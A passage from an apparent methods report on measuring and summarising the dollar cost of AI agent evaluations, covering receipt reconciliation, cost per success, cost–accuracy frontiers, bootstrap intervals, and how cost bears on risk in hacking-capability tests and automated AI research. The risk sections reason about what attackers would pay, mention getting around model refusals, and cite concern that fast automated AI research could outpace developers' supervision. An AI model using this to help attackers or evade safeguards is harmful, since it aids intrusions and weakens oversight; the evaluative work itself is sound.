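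Rerunning the missing tasks makes sense if a logging fault destroyed the receipts and the evaluator has fixed the fault. Repeating Arjmandi's 58 attempts at $4.97 each would have cost about $288. The new runs would show the average cost of such runs, but not what the originals cost. If the long runs crash again and the evaluator keeps only the runs that finish, the bias returns.

Checking the records against the bill is the only remedy here that can reveal spending nobody recorded. It works best if each arm has its own account or workspace. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* reports daily dollar costs by workspace and per-minute token usage by workspace or API key. If the two Opus arms had used separate workspaces, each would have had its own total, and nobody would have had to allocate the $288. Separate workspaces also prevent one arm from reading text cached at the other's expense. Anthropic's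 *Get Cost Report* now marks the daily cost report as a legacy service and directs new users to a replacement.

Comparing records with the bill can also go wrong. *Who Pays for the KV Cache?* (2026) simulated a company that sent most of its model calls through a gateway, while one team called the providers directly. The gateway's records covered only 72.1% of the invoices. Adding the providers' records to the gateway's counted $11,815 twice. Software that read only the first page of the billing data found about a quarter of the spending.

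Individual entries can also be wrong even when the total is right. In *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* (2026), the software assigned each increase in token use to the next result the agent submitted. It assigned one result 45.5 million tokens from the interval between two campaigns. The mean was 633,301 tokens per result with that entry and 519,931 without it.

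Some comparisons that look like reconciliation use an estimated cost instead of a bill. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, rebuilt the cost of 2,848 Claude Code runs from token counts. The rebuilt cost of the typical run differed from the recorded cost by about 1%, but 8.7% of the total remained unexplained, so the gap was probably concentrated in a minority of runs. They call the recorded cost "billed", but it comes from the same SDK field that Anthropic describes as an estimate. The rebuilt and recorded costs could therefore omit the same calls.

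Evaluators who have the full bill can use the part their records don't explain to estimate how much spending went unrecorded. In *The Two-Ledger Model*, Acharya (2026) planted unrecorded spending in simulated company accounts and estimated its share by reconciliation to within 0.24 percentage points. Real accounts may be messier, with discounts, late charges and several projects on one invoice.

### An acceptance test for complete receipts

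An evaluator can claim complete receipts for a comparison if every arm passes these checks:

1. **Every attempt opens a record.** The harness numbers each request before sending it, including retries. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, used a counter of this kind to enforce a limit on calls. If the harness can't write the record, it stops.
2. **Every record closes.** Each one ends with a usage report from the provider or harness. A record marked "unknown" fails the test, as does a zero that only means the data never arrived.
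3. **Every call counts once.** No response identifier appears twice in the total, and subagents' calls are neither missing nor duplicated.
4. **The token fields have the expected meaning.** The evaluator sends the same prompt through each harness with caching on and off. The logged total input should be the same both times.
5. **Receipts survive failures.** In a rehearsal, the evaluator kills a run, interrupts a reply, triggers the time limit and resumes a session, then checks that the usage is still there.
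6. **Each arm's total matches its own bill.** The evaluator sets a tolerance in advance, such as 2%, and waits for late charges before comparing.

The first check is worth doing because in Arjmandi's first rehearsal a data-format bug blocked every entry in the cost log. The spending limit relied on that log, and 72 paid sessions ran before anyone noticed. The last check can't replace the others, because a missing call and a duplicate of similar size would cancel out.

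If an arm fails this check, its results may still be useful. The evaluator should describe the receipts as incomplete and publish the number of runs affected, the unallocated spending and the bounds on the cost ratio.

### When one arm costs far more

One could object that all this costs more than it is worth if one arm is obviously cheaper. The bounds partly support this objection. If arm A is the cheaper one, missing spending can't reverse the order as long as

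R < a × B/b − A

Suppose two arms have the same number of passes, recorded costs of $100 and $1,000, and $200 of unallocated spending. The true cost ratio is between 3.3 and 12, so the first arm is certainly cheaper. A buyer who only wants to know which arm is cheaper doesn't need to trace the $200. In the Opus comparison, the order would have been certain with up to about $100 unallocated, but $288 was unallocated.

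However, the formula assumes that the recorded costs are correct, and a wide gap may come from an accounting error. Most of the elevenfold difference between the two Opus arms in Arjmandi's original log came from counting cached tokens twice, though a gap that large would have seemed conclusive.

Evaluators should therefore always check the token fields and compare the total with the bill, which takes a few test calls and a look at the account. Tracing every receipt is worthwhile when the missing spending could change the ranking, or when someone needs to know the size of the difference. For example, if the cost ratio could be between 3.3 and 12, a buyer willing to pay up to five times as much for a faster agent still can't decide whether to buy it.

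## Summarising cost across runs

With complete records, an evaluator knows what every run cost and whether it passed. A published comparison has to reduce thousands of these results to a few summary numbers, and the choice of summary can change which arm looks better.

### Two arms and six summaries

Suppose arms A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once. Arm A passes 50 and costs $200 in total, while arm B passes 60 and costs $300.

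| Summary | Calculation | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | Total spending divided by the number of runs | Forecasting a bill |
| Median cost | The cost of the middle run when runs are in order of cost | Telling a user what a typical run costs |
| Cost per success | Total spending divided by the number of passing runs | Buying successes when failures can be retried |
| Extra cost of each additional success | Difference in total spending divided by difference in passing runs | Choosing between a cheap arm and a better one |
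| Score at a fixed expenditure | Pass rate at a given sum per task | Working with a fixed budget |
| Expenditure at a fixed score | Smallest sum per task that reaches a given pass rate | Meeting a required pass rate |

The mean cost per run is $2 in arm A and $3 in arm B, and the cost per success is $4 in arm A and $5 in arm B. Over 100 runs per arm, switching from A to B adds ten successes for an extra $100, or $10 per additional success. This is twice arm B's average cost per success, because that average includes the 50 successes that arm A already achieves at $4 each.

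Suppose each task gets one attempt, and a success is worth V dollars and a failure nothing. The average gain per task is then 0.5V − 2 with arm A and 0.6V − 3 with arm B. At V = $8, arm A gains $2.00 and arm B gains $1.80. At V = $20, arm A gains $8 and arm B gains $9. The gains are equal at V = $10, which is the extra cost of each additional success with arm B. A buyer who compared only cost per success would choose arm A even when V is above $10.

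The last two summaries require a capability curve with dollars as the budget. Suppose arm A reaches 50% at $2 per task, 55% at $3 and 60% at $6, while arm B reaches 45% at $2 and 60% at $3. Arm A is 5 points ahead at $2 and 5 points behind at $3. Reaching 60% costs $6 per task with arm A and $3 with arm B. If a buyer needs 90% and neither arm reaches that score at any budget, expenditure at that score has no finite value.

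*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports scores on hacking challenges at fixed spending caps. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a cap of $0.80 and 86.3% with a cap of $2.10. One score is enough if scores level off at a modest budget, but if they are still rising, a report should give scores at several budgets. A cap of $3 per task is stricter than an average of $3, which allows $20 for a hard task if the others are cheap.

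### Why the median can't predict the bill

If nine runs cost $1 each and a tenth costs $41, the total is $50, the mean is $5 and the median is $1. Total cost always equals the mean times the number of runs, so 1,000 more runs with the same mix of costs would cost $5,000. An evaluator who used the median instead, or dropped the $41 run as an outlier, would estimate only $1,000.

But the mean is harder to estimate. If one run in ten costs $41, a sample of ten runs has a 35% chance of including no such run, in which case its mean would be only $1. The median is more stable, and users can estimate the cost of a single run from it, especially alongside a high percentile.

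In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), four agents with statistically tied pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had median costs per run between $0.44 and $2.47. Their total bills could differ by more or less than these medians do, because long runs can account for much of the total. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), where the average task cost an estimated $48.40, most spending went on unsolved tasks and on the last hour.

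### What cost per success assumes

If N runs cost T dollars in total and S of them pass, then

cost per success = T/S = (T/N) / (S/N) = mean cost / pass rate

As a description of past spending, this only requires at least one success. Using it to predict what the next success will cost takes more assumptions. Suppose an agent passes a task with probability R and an attempt costs C on average. If E is the expected number of attempts until the first success, then

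E = 1 + (1 − R) × E, so E = 1/R

because the agent always makes one attempt and starts again with probability 1 − R. The expected cost is therefore C/R. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use this quantity, calculated separately for each problem, to compare models.

The derivation assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results, and that someone can recognise a success and stop. With a free and reliable check, a user of arm A could retry its 50 failures for another $100. If each retry passes half the time, arm A ends with 75 successes for $300, compared with arm B's 60 for the same money. But if arm A can never solve those 50 tasks, it ends with 50 successes for $300. After the first round, arm A's cost per success is $4 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires repeated runs of each task.

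Pooling tasks of different difficulty can also understate the cost of solving all of them. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and the agent always solves one task but solves another only 10% of the time. The pooled pass rate is 55%, which gives a cost per success of $1.82. Solving both tasks would cost $1 + $10 = $11 on average, or $5.50 per task. If the agent never solves the second task, the pooled figure is only $2, even though the agent could not solve both tasks at any cost.

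If a person has to check the answers, at h dollars per attempt, the cost per success rises to (C + h)/R. A $6 review raises it to $16 in arm A and $15 in arm B, so B becomes the cheaper arm. When a review costs more than the break-even price of $3, the arm with the higher pass rate is cheaper because it produces fewer failures to review.

If no run succeeds, cost per success is undefined, but an evaluator can still report a lower bound. At $2 per run, the earlier 26% limit on the success rate after ten failed runs implies that a success probably costs at least $2/0.26, or about $7.70. Reporting the $20 spent so far would wrongly suggest that one run had succeeded.

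A weak model can also have a low cost per success. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a solved task cost $19 with Hunyuan hy4 and $838 with GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest pass rate. Running the whole benchmark cost about $285 with Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra. These figures imply that Hunyuan hy4 solved about 15 tasks and GPT-6 Astra about 36, so each additional solved task cost roughly $1,400. Whether that is too much depends on the value of a solved task and on whether a cheaper model could solve the same ones.

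### The budget with the cheapest successes

Cost per success depends on where the evaluator stops the runs. In the earlier capability curve example, four runs succeeded at 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens, and a fifth had not succeeded by 10 million. The table assumes that every million tokens costs $1 and that a run ends as soon as it succeeds.

| Cap (million tokens) | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success | Cost of the additional success |
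|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $2.00 | 1 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.9 | $4.00 | 2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $10.30 | 3 | $3.43 | $6.30 |
| 8 | $20.30 | 4 | $5.08 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $22.30 | 4 | $5.58 | No additional success |

With a cap below 0.4 million tokens, no runs succeed, so all spending is wasted. Cost per success is lowest at a cap of 0.4 million tokens, where it is $2. It rises above that before returning to $2 at 0.9 million, and is higher at every larger cap. Raising the cap reduces cost per success if the additional successes cost less than the average so far, and increases it if they cost more.

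If the five runs are attempts at the same task and retries are independent, stopping at 0.9 million tokens and starting again is a cheap way to get a success. If they are attempts at five different tasks, a restart may not help with one that needs 8 million tokens, so the evaluator has to compare the last column with the value of a success. If a success is worth $8, it makes sense to raise the cap to 3 million tokens but not to 8 million.

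### Adding a human to the comparison

Because C/R is infinite for a problem that a model never solves, Erol and colleagues include a human expert as a fallback. For each problem they take the lower of the model's C/R and the expert's fee, and they average the results over the problems. They call the lowest cost among the available options the frontier cost-of-pass.

One study tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on six sets of up to 128 questions, with eight attempts at each question. The cheapest models did best on two-digit addition, which nearly all of them could do. On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, the average cost per problem was $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $15.33 with Llama 3.1 8B, although a single attempt cost only about 2 cents with o3-mini and 0.02 cents with Llama.

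Almost all of Llama's average cost of $15.33 per problem is the expert's fee. Erol and colleagues assume that a tutor charges up to $100 an hour and needs 12 minutes per problem, or $20 per problem. The competition has 30 problems, and 23/30 of $20 is $15.33, so Llama apparently failed 23 of them in all eight attempts. When they used Indian pay rates instead, the averages fell to $0.49 for o3-mini and $3.49 for Llama, with no change in either model.

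This summary suits an employer who needs every task done and can choose between a model and a human expert. It assumes the employer knows in advance which problems to give to the expert. The result also depends on the number of attempts, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a 66% chance of failing it eight times in a row.

Erol and colleagues also tested majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer wins. Three or four votes produced no economic gain on any of the six sets. This is unsurprising, because three votes triple the cost of an attempt and would have to more than triple the pass rate on a problem to lower its cost-of-pass. But voting is mainly useful to people who can't check answers, and cost-of-pass assumes that they can, so the result is little help in deciding whether those people should use it.

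### A low list price and a high bill

Buyers often compare models by their price per token. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this predicts actual spending, using eight models on 12 tasks, including mathematics, coding and agent work. In 32% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its actual cost across all the tasks was 38% higher.

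The main reasons were differences in the number of reasoning tokens and, for agents, in the number of turns. For example, in the first version of the study, published in March, GPT-5.2 solved a competition problem with 1,023 output tokens at $14 per million, which cost 1.4 cents. Gemini 3 Flash reached the same answer by a similar method but used 12,335 output tokens at $3 per million, which cost 3.7 cents.

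The largest reversal was 28-fold, which matches the gap in the March version between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Chen and colleagues ran without extended thinking. They give a 6.2-fold reversal as an example among models that all used extended thinking. They defined the list price as the sum of the input and output prices, and a different weighting could change how many pairs count as reversed.

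A reversal also doesn't show that the model with the lower list price is worse value. As *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out, Chen and colleagues analyse cost separately from quality. If one model costs 38% more than another and passes 50% more often, it costs less per success.

In the most extreme case, repeated runs of one query varied 9.7-fold in reasoning tokens. In the March version, three models answered each of 60 competition problems six times, and the longest reasoning was on average 2.6 times as long as the shortest. Such variation makes the cost of a single query hard to predict, but most of it averages out over a benchmark. The standard deviation for a query was typically 29% of the mean, so chance variation between runs would change an average over 100 similar queries by only about 3%. It is therefore unlikely to explain large reversals over a whole benchmark.

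### Reading a cost–accuracy frontier

A chart of accuracy against cost lets a buyer compare many arms at once. The frontier connects the arms that offer the best accuracy for their cost. The following example adds three arms to A and B.

| Arm | Mean cost | Pass rate | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 50% | Yes |
| B | $3.00 | 60% | Yes |
| C | $4.00 | 58% | No, because B is cheaper and better |
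| D | $2.50 | 52% | No, because using A for half of the tasks and B for the rest gives 55% at the same cost |
| E | $1.00 | 20% | No, because using A for half of the tasks and skipping the rest gives 25% at the same cost |

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor et al.) draws the frontier by allowing random mixtures of two agents and including the point where a buyer uses no agent and pays nothing. These mixtures describe averages over many tasks, so they don't help a buyer who needs one particular task done. Mixing an agent with the no-agent point also means skipping some tasks, which is not always an option.

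The slope of the frontier gives two of the summaries above. From the zero point to arm A, each dollar buys 25 percentage points, or $4 per success. From A to B, each dollar buys 10 points, or $10 per additional success. The line gets flatter towards the right because each further success costs more. In *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about analog circuits, a score of about 88% cost under $3 for 150 answers and a score of about 95% cost $8, a difference of about $0.70 per point. The last 3.5 points cost another $20, or almost $6 per point.

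Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, a mean of $1.84 per run. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's cost-accuracy frontier. The most expensive model was on it in only one benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it in seven. That is partly because a very cheap model can be on the frontier even with a low score. A buyer who needs 60% accuracy can ignore every model that scores below that, even if it is on the frontier.

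Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard website shows how much costs can differ between arms with similar scores. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, two arms both scored 9.2%, but one cost $111.11 and the other $1.74. On Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, GPT-5 scored 42.3% for $171 in one harness, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% for $1,577 in another. The site covers 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models, so it is more useful for examples than for current buying advice.

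Price changes can move arms onto or off the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in dollars, but in three when they measured it in tokens. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release. A frontier in dollars should therefore be reported with the date of the prices used.

Regrading can also change the cost per success. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce research results, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 77.8% for $87.16. After Princeton University corrected grading errors by hand, the score for the same work rose to 95.5% and the cost per success fell by almost a fifth.

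Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Accuracy was equal or lower with higher effort in 21 of the 36, although their abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. If higher effort were equally likely to help or not, a split at least this uneven would occur about 40% of the time. The result is good evidence that more reasoning did not reliably help these models, but weak evidence that it hurt them. The high setting for the Claude models was only 4,096 reasoning tokens, a quarter of what McFadyen and colleagues later allowed per call.

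### Intervals from resampled tasks

All of these summaries would be different with another sample of tasks. An evaluator can estimate by how much with a bootstrap, which treats the tasks in the benchmark as a stand-in for the wider population:

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, keep the costs and results of all its runs in every arm.
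3. Recalculate the summary from the new totals.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In step 3, cost per success is total cost divided by total passes. An average of per-task ratios would be undefined if any task had no passes. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) uses the same drawn tasks for every arm to keep the comparison paired, and *Beyond Success Rate* keeps all three runs of a task together. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) applies this method to differences in cost over 40 tasks with three runs each.

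In the example with arms A and B, suppose every run costs exactly $2 in arm A and $3 in arm B. Of the 100 tasks, both arms pass 48, only B passes 12, only A passes 2 and neither passes 38. The approximate 95% intervals are as follows.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per success, arm A | $4 | $3.30 to $5.00 |
| Cost per success, arm B | $5 | $4.30 to $6.00 |
| Difference in cost per success | $1 | $0.40 to $1.60 |
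| Extra cost of each additional success | $10 | $6 to $34 |

The first two intervals overlap, but the paired difference is clearly above zero because mostly the same tasks are hard for both arms. *Beyond Success Rate* has a real example with pass rates. The intervals for GPT-5.5 (87.2% to 99.2%) and DeepSeek v4 Flash (76.9% to 94.9%) overlap, but the paired difference is 7.7 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 15.4.

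The extra cost of each additional success is much less certain because its denominator, the difference in pass rates, is small. If the interval for that difference includes zero, the ratio can be arbitrarily large or change sign, so the evaluator should report the differences in cost and pass rate separately.

Resampling runs instead of tasks estimates only how much the result would change if the same tasks were run again. Even resampling tasks can't correct for a benchmark whose tasks are unlike the buyer's, and neither can more attempts, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out.

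Resampling runs can give wrong intervals when successes are rare, as in Erol and colleagues' analysis. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their original cost estimates for all ten models fall below the corresponding 95% intervals. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate is $18.58 and the interval is $23.11 to $28.09. This is probably because a question with one pass in eight attempts has no passes in 34% of resamples, and the cost then includes the expert's fee of about $58. A question with no passes can never gain one, so the errors all raise the cost.

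Resampling can't reveal costs that are missing from the data either. If the sample happens to contain only $1 runs, every resample will have a mean of $1, and the interval will have zero width. Resampling also can't account for spending without receipts, which needs the separate bounds described earlier.

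## What cost says about risk

Suppose two models each break into half of the simulated networks in a safety test, one at a mean cost of $20 per run and the other at $20,000. The cheaper model seems more dangerous because more people can afford to use it and to try again if they fail, and a well-funded group can attack many targets at once. This is the case for reporting mean cost alongside capability, though its strength depends on how attacks work outside the test.

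### Who can pay

The cost of running a model keeps attackers out only if they can't afford it. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published a study of hacking tasks in which the cost was mostly low enough for attackers to afford. They tested models released through November 2025 with much larger budgets than usual, 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, and a few of the hardest came close to $100.

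Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show this trend but too small to give precise success rates. It also can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the harness.

On the difficult challenges, cost per success was lowest at an intermediate budget, which evaluators have to find for each model and set of tasks. An attacker who can retry would stop each run at about that budget, so an evaluation that reports cost per success only at a larger cap overstates what the attacker would have to pay.

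Almost anyone who wants to break into a network can afford $60, so halving that cost hardly makes a model more dangerous. Cost is more informative when it separates one group of attackers from another. For example, a price of $100,000 rules out most individuals but few states or large criminal groups.

When tokens are cheap, a model's refusals can exclude more people than its price does. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at a set of hacking challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. Because refusals cost almost nothing, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest reported cost per solved challenge, $0.42, although it solved only 9.4%. These figures don't show what either model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model that anyone can download, refused nothing and solved 86.4% at $1.45 each. GPT-5.5 solved the most, 94.1%, at $1.16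 each.

The true cost of one success was probably about a third of these amounts. Each agent attempted every challenge three times, and the totals seem to cover all three attempts. DeepSeek v4 Pro's total, for example, averages $1.70 per challenge across 38 challenges, which is more than the $0.75 cap on a single attempt. Dividing total spending by the number of successful attempts gives about $0.39 for GPT-5.5 and $0.48 for DeepSeek v4 Flash.

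### Trying again, and attacking many targets

A low price makes retries affordable, but the attacker also needs the chance to retry. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with 100 million tokens each. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Its progress had not levelled off at the token limit. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker would need 3.3 attempts on average to succeed, and would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

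Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model completed the attack in six of ten attempts a month later. That would halve the expected number of attempts needed to succeed, though a change from three successes to six could easily be chance. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

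AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, a failed first attempt may lead defenders to block the second. Dividing the mean cost per attempt by the success rate would then understate the cost of a success, because later attempts would be less likely to succeed than the first.

Someone who searches for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer faces no such limit, because nobody sees the failed attempts and each one costs only money. The argument from repetition is strongest for this kind of work.

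The type of attack also affects whether a low cost allows attacks at scale. If each victim requires a separate run, cost per success limits the number of victims. But an attacker pays only once to find a flaw in a widely used program and can then exploit it many times. A flaw that costs $100,000 to find could allow far more harm than a $10 break-in, so a safety report should not rank abilities by cost alone.

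Defenders can use the same models. The software developer Willison (2026) describes security as a spending contest in which defenders must spend more tokens on finding a system's flaws than attackers will. Users of open-source software can share that cost. But more spending doesn't always help defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* also tested agents on investigating past attacks from log data. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score on this task only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

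### The price of a successful search

Readers can mistake the cost of one famous success for the usual cost of such successes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new US digital signature standard. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK had survived two years of expert review but had not been deployed. The work took the model about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher, and cost roughly $100,000.

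That is the price of one successful search. To calculate a mean cost or a cost per success, Anthropic would have to add up the cost of every comparable search, including those that found nothing. Anthropic describes some of these searches. When researchers first pointed the model at simplified versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, the model reported in early runs that there was nothing easy to find. After changes to the instructions, it found a faster attack on one simplified version, in a search that also cost about $100,000. Later searches produced practical attacks on simplified versions of two other ciphers and some limited improvements elsewhere, but Anthropic considers the HAWK and AES attacks its strongest so far.

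Anthropic doesn't report how many searches it ran or what they cost in total. If it ran ten searches at $100,000 each and two succeeded, the cost per success would be $500,000. With 50 searches and the same two successes, it would be $2.5 million. An attacker who budgeted $100,000 based only on the HAWK result would probably find nothing.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, include failed runs in the cost they report. They ran the model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, a mean of under $20 per run. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If only the most serious flaw counts as a success, the cost per success is almost $20,000,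 about 400 times the cost of the run that found it. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 and all of them count, the cost per success is about $500.

The number of flaws found is also hard to interpret without knowing how much was spent to find them. Anthropic's programme for securing important software with this model includes up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI notes that a jump in discoveries may therefore reflect a sharp rise in spending, and that earlier models might have found the same flaws.

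### When AI research is cheaper without people

In AI research, the relevant comparison is between an agent's cost and a researcher's. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview, David Rein of METR explains that this matters for safety because, if AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, progress could become so fast that developers no longer evaluate or supervise their models properly.

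METR (2026) proposes to measure how close agents are to that point with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is better value, and above it the human is. If a human needs h dollars for each 1% of improvement, and an agent has achieved g(x) percent after spending x dollars, the horizon is the value of x at which

g(x) = x / h

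This assumes that the agent makes faster progress at first but slows down more than the human does.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Since 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of them estimated that six of their improvements, which together gave a 9.8% gain, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had a language model estimate from the code how many hours each improvement took. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

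Six models then worked on the March 2026 record, with 32 GPUs for experiments and budgets of around $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table shows how the two highest horizons change with the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost per 1% | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
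|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed human cost tenfold raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and reverses the ranking of the two models. METR calls its estimate of human cost highly uncertain, so the dollar figures are weak evidence. There is much stronger evidence that some models made real progress and others made none.

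By the end, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster, a gain that would cost about $3,750 in human labour. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of that gain, because some changes were too closely fitted to the contest's rules. METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of labour into the contest, and concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on it.

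GPU experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs, so counting only tokens would have made the agents look several times cheaper. METR thinks its harness used the GPUs inefficiently, but it also thinks cheaper experiments would not change the horizons dramatically. By the time the agents fell behind, they had slowed down so much that the horizon depended mainly on how much they could improve at all.

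The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so it provides little evidence about the best current models. It also measured agents working alone, although most researchers use AI as an assistant. If an agent never falls behind, the horizon has no finite value, so the metric would stop working in the most worrying case. METR says that this result across all of frontier AI research would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

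### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

Time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, have grown quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that part of this growth came from steeply rising spending. He used a METR chart of each model's time horizon at each level of spending. For each model, he divided the cost of a task it completes half the time by the hours a human would need, which gives an hourly cost to compare with an engineer's $120 an hour.

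GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. The cost per task therefore rose from about $10 to $240, roughly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour on the longest tasks it could manage. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, although the correlation was weak. Ord considers this moderate evidence that the longest tasks are becoming uneconomic and that practical use will fall further behind the headline trend.

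Rein, by contrast, estimates that METR's limit of about 8 million tokens for recent models made running them on longer tasks at least ten times cheaper than hiring a human expert. He had no exact figures, and he expects very long tasks to become expensive eventually.

Part of the disagreement may come from the prices in the chart. Ord himself suspects that the costs for OpenAI's models are too high, because METR had estimated them from the price of an older model. If GPT-5 had the 8-million-token limit that Rein describes, a cost of $240 would mean a price of at least $30 per million tokens. Agents mostly use input tokens, and $30 is three times the input price of Claude Fable 5. But a wrong price would change the costs of short and long tasks by the same factor, so it can't explain the 25-fold increase.

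The increase describes one model approaching its limit and may not hold from one model to the next. In AISI's power law for software and hacking tasks, doubling the human time at most doubled the tokens needed by the successful run that used the fewest tokens, so tokens per human hour stayed the same or fell for such runs. Both patterns can hold if a model costs much more per human hour on tasks it can barely do, while a better model does the same tasks at an ordinary rate. The gotree rebuild in MirrorCode cost $251 for at least two weeks of human work, or about $3 per hour, though it is a single task that suits agents unusually well.

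*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how much of the progress on three benchmarks came with higher spending. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, record scores improved 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost. The difference was 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Spending therefore seems to explain a good deal of the progress on GPQA Diamond and little on the other two, but the SWE-bench Verified estimate rests on very few models.

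### How long a high price lasts

An ability that is too expensive for most attackers today may soon be affordable to them. Gundlach and colleagues combined token counts with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how quickly the cost of reaching a given score falls. The table covers models that offered the best score for their price at the time.

| Benchmark | Price divided each year by | 90% interval |
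|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Over the same period, the cost of matching the best available score rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Both trends can hold because each new record needs much more computation, even as older abilities get cheaper. A dangerous ability may therefore first appear at a very high price and become much cheaper within a few years.

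Epoch AI found a wider range, with prices for a fixed level of performance falling between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond became 40 times cheaper each year. The fastest falls were the most recent in the data, and Epoch AI is unsure whether they will last. These figures are prices per token, so they don't reflect that newer models often use more tokens per answer. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their own estimates are lower.

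If the cost of an ability is divided by r each year, an ability that costs C dollars now will cost B dollars after

t = log(C/B) / log(r) years

The cost of a $100,000 search would fall to $1,000 in two years if prices fell by a factor of 10 each year (r = 10), in just under three years with r = 5, and in more than six with r = 2. We don't know which of these rates is closest for cyberattacks. Neither estimate covers long attacks by agents, and the interval for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark most like them, is wide enough to include rising prices.

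A high attack cost can still be useful information, because it gives defenders time to fix flaws and developers time to build safeguards. But a safety claim that depends on cost needs an expiry date, and evaluators should re-estimate the cost of the attack before then.

### What an attacker would really pay

The evaluator's mean cost also depends on choices that an attacker might make differently. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in several harnesses on the same ten tasks, which involved finding software flaws, and included failed runs in its totals.

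| Harness | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 100% | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | 50% | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench's agent | 50% | $49.34 | $9.87 |

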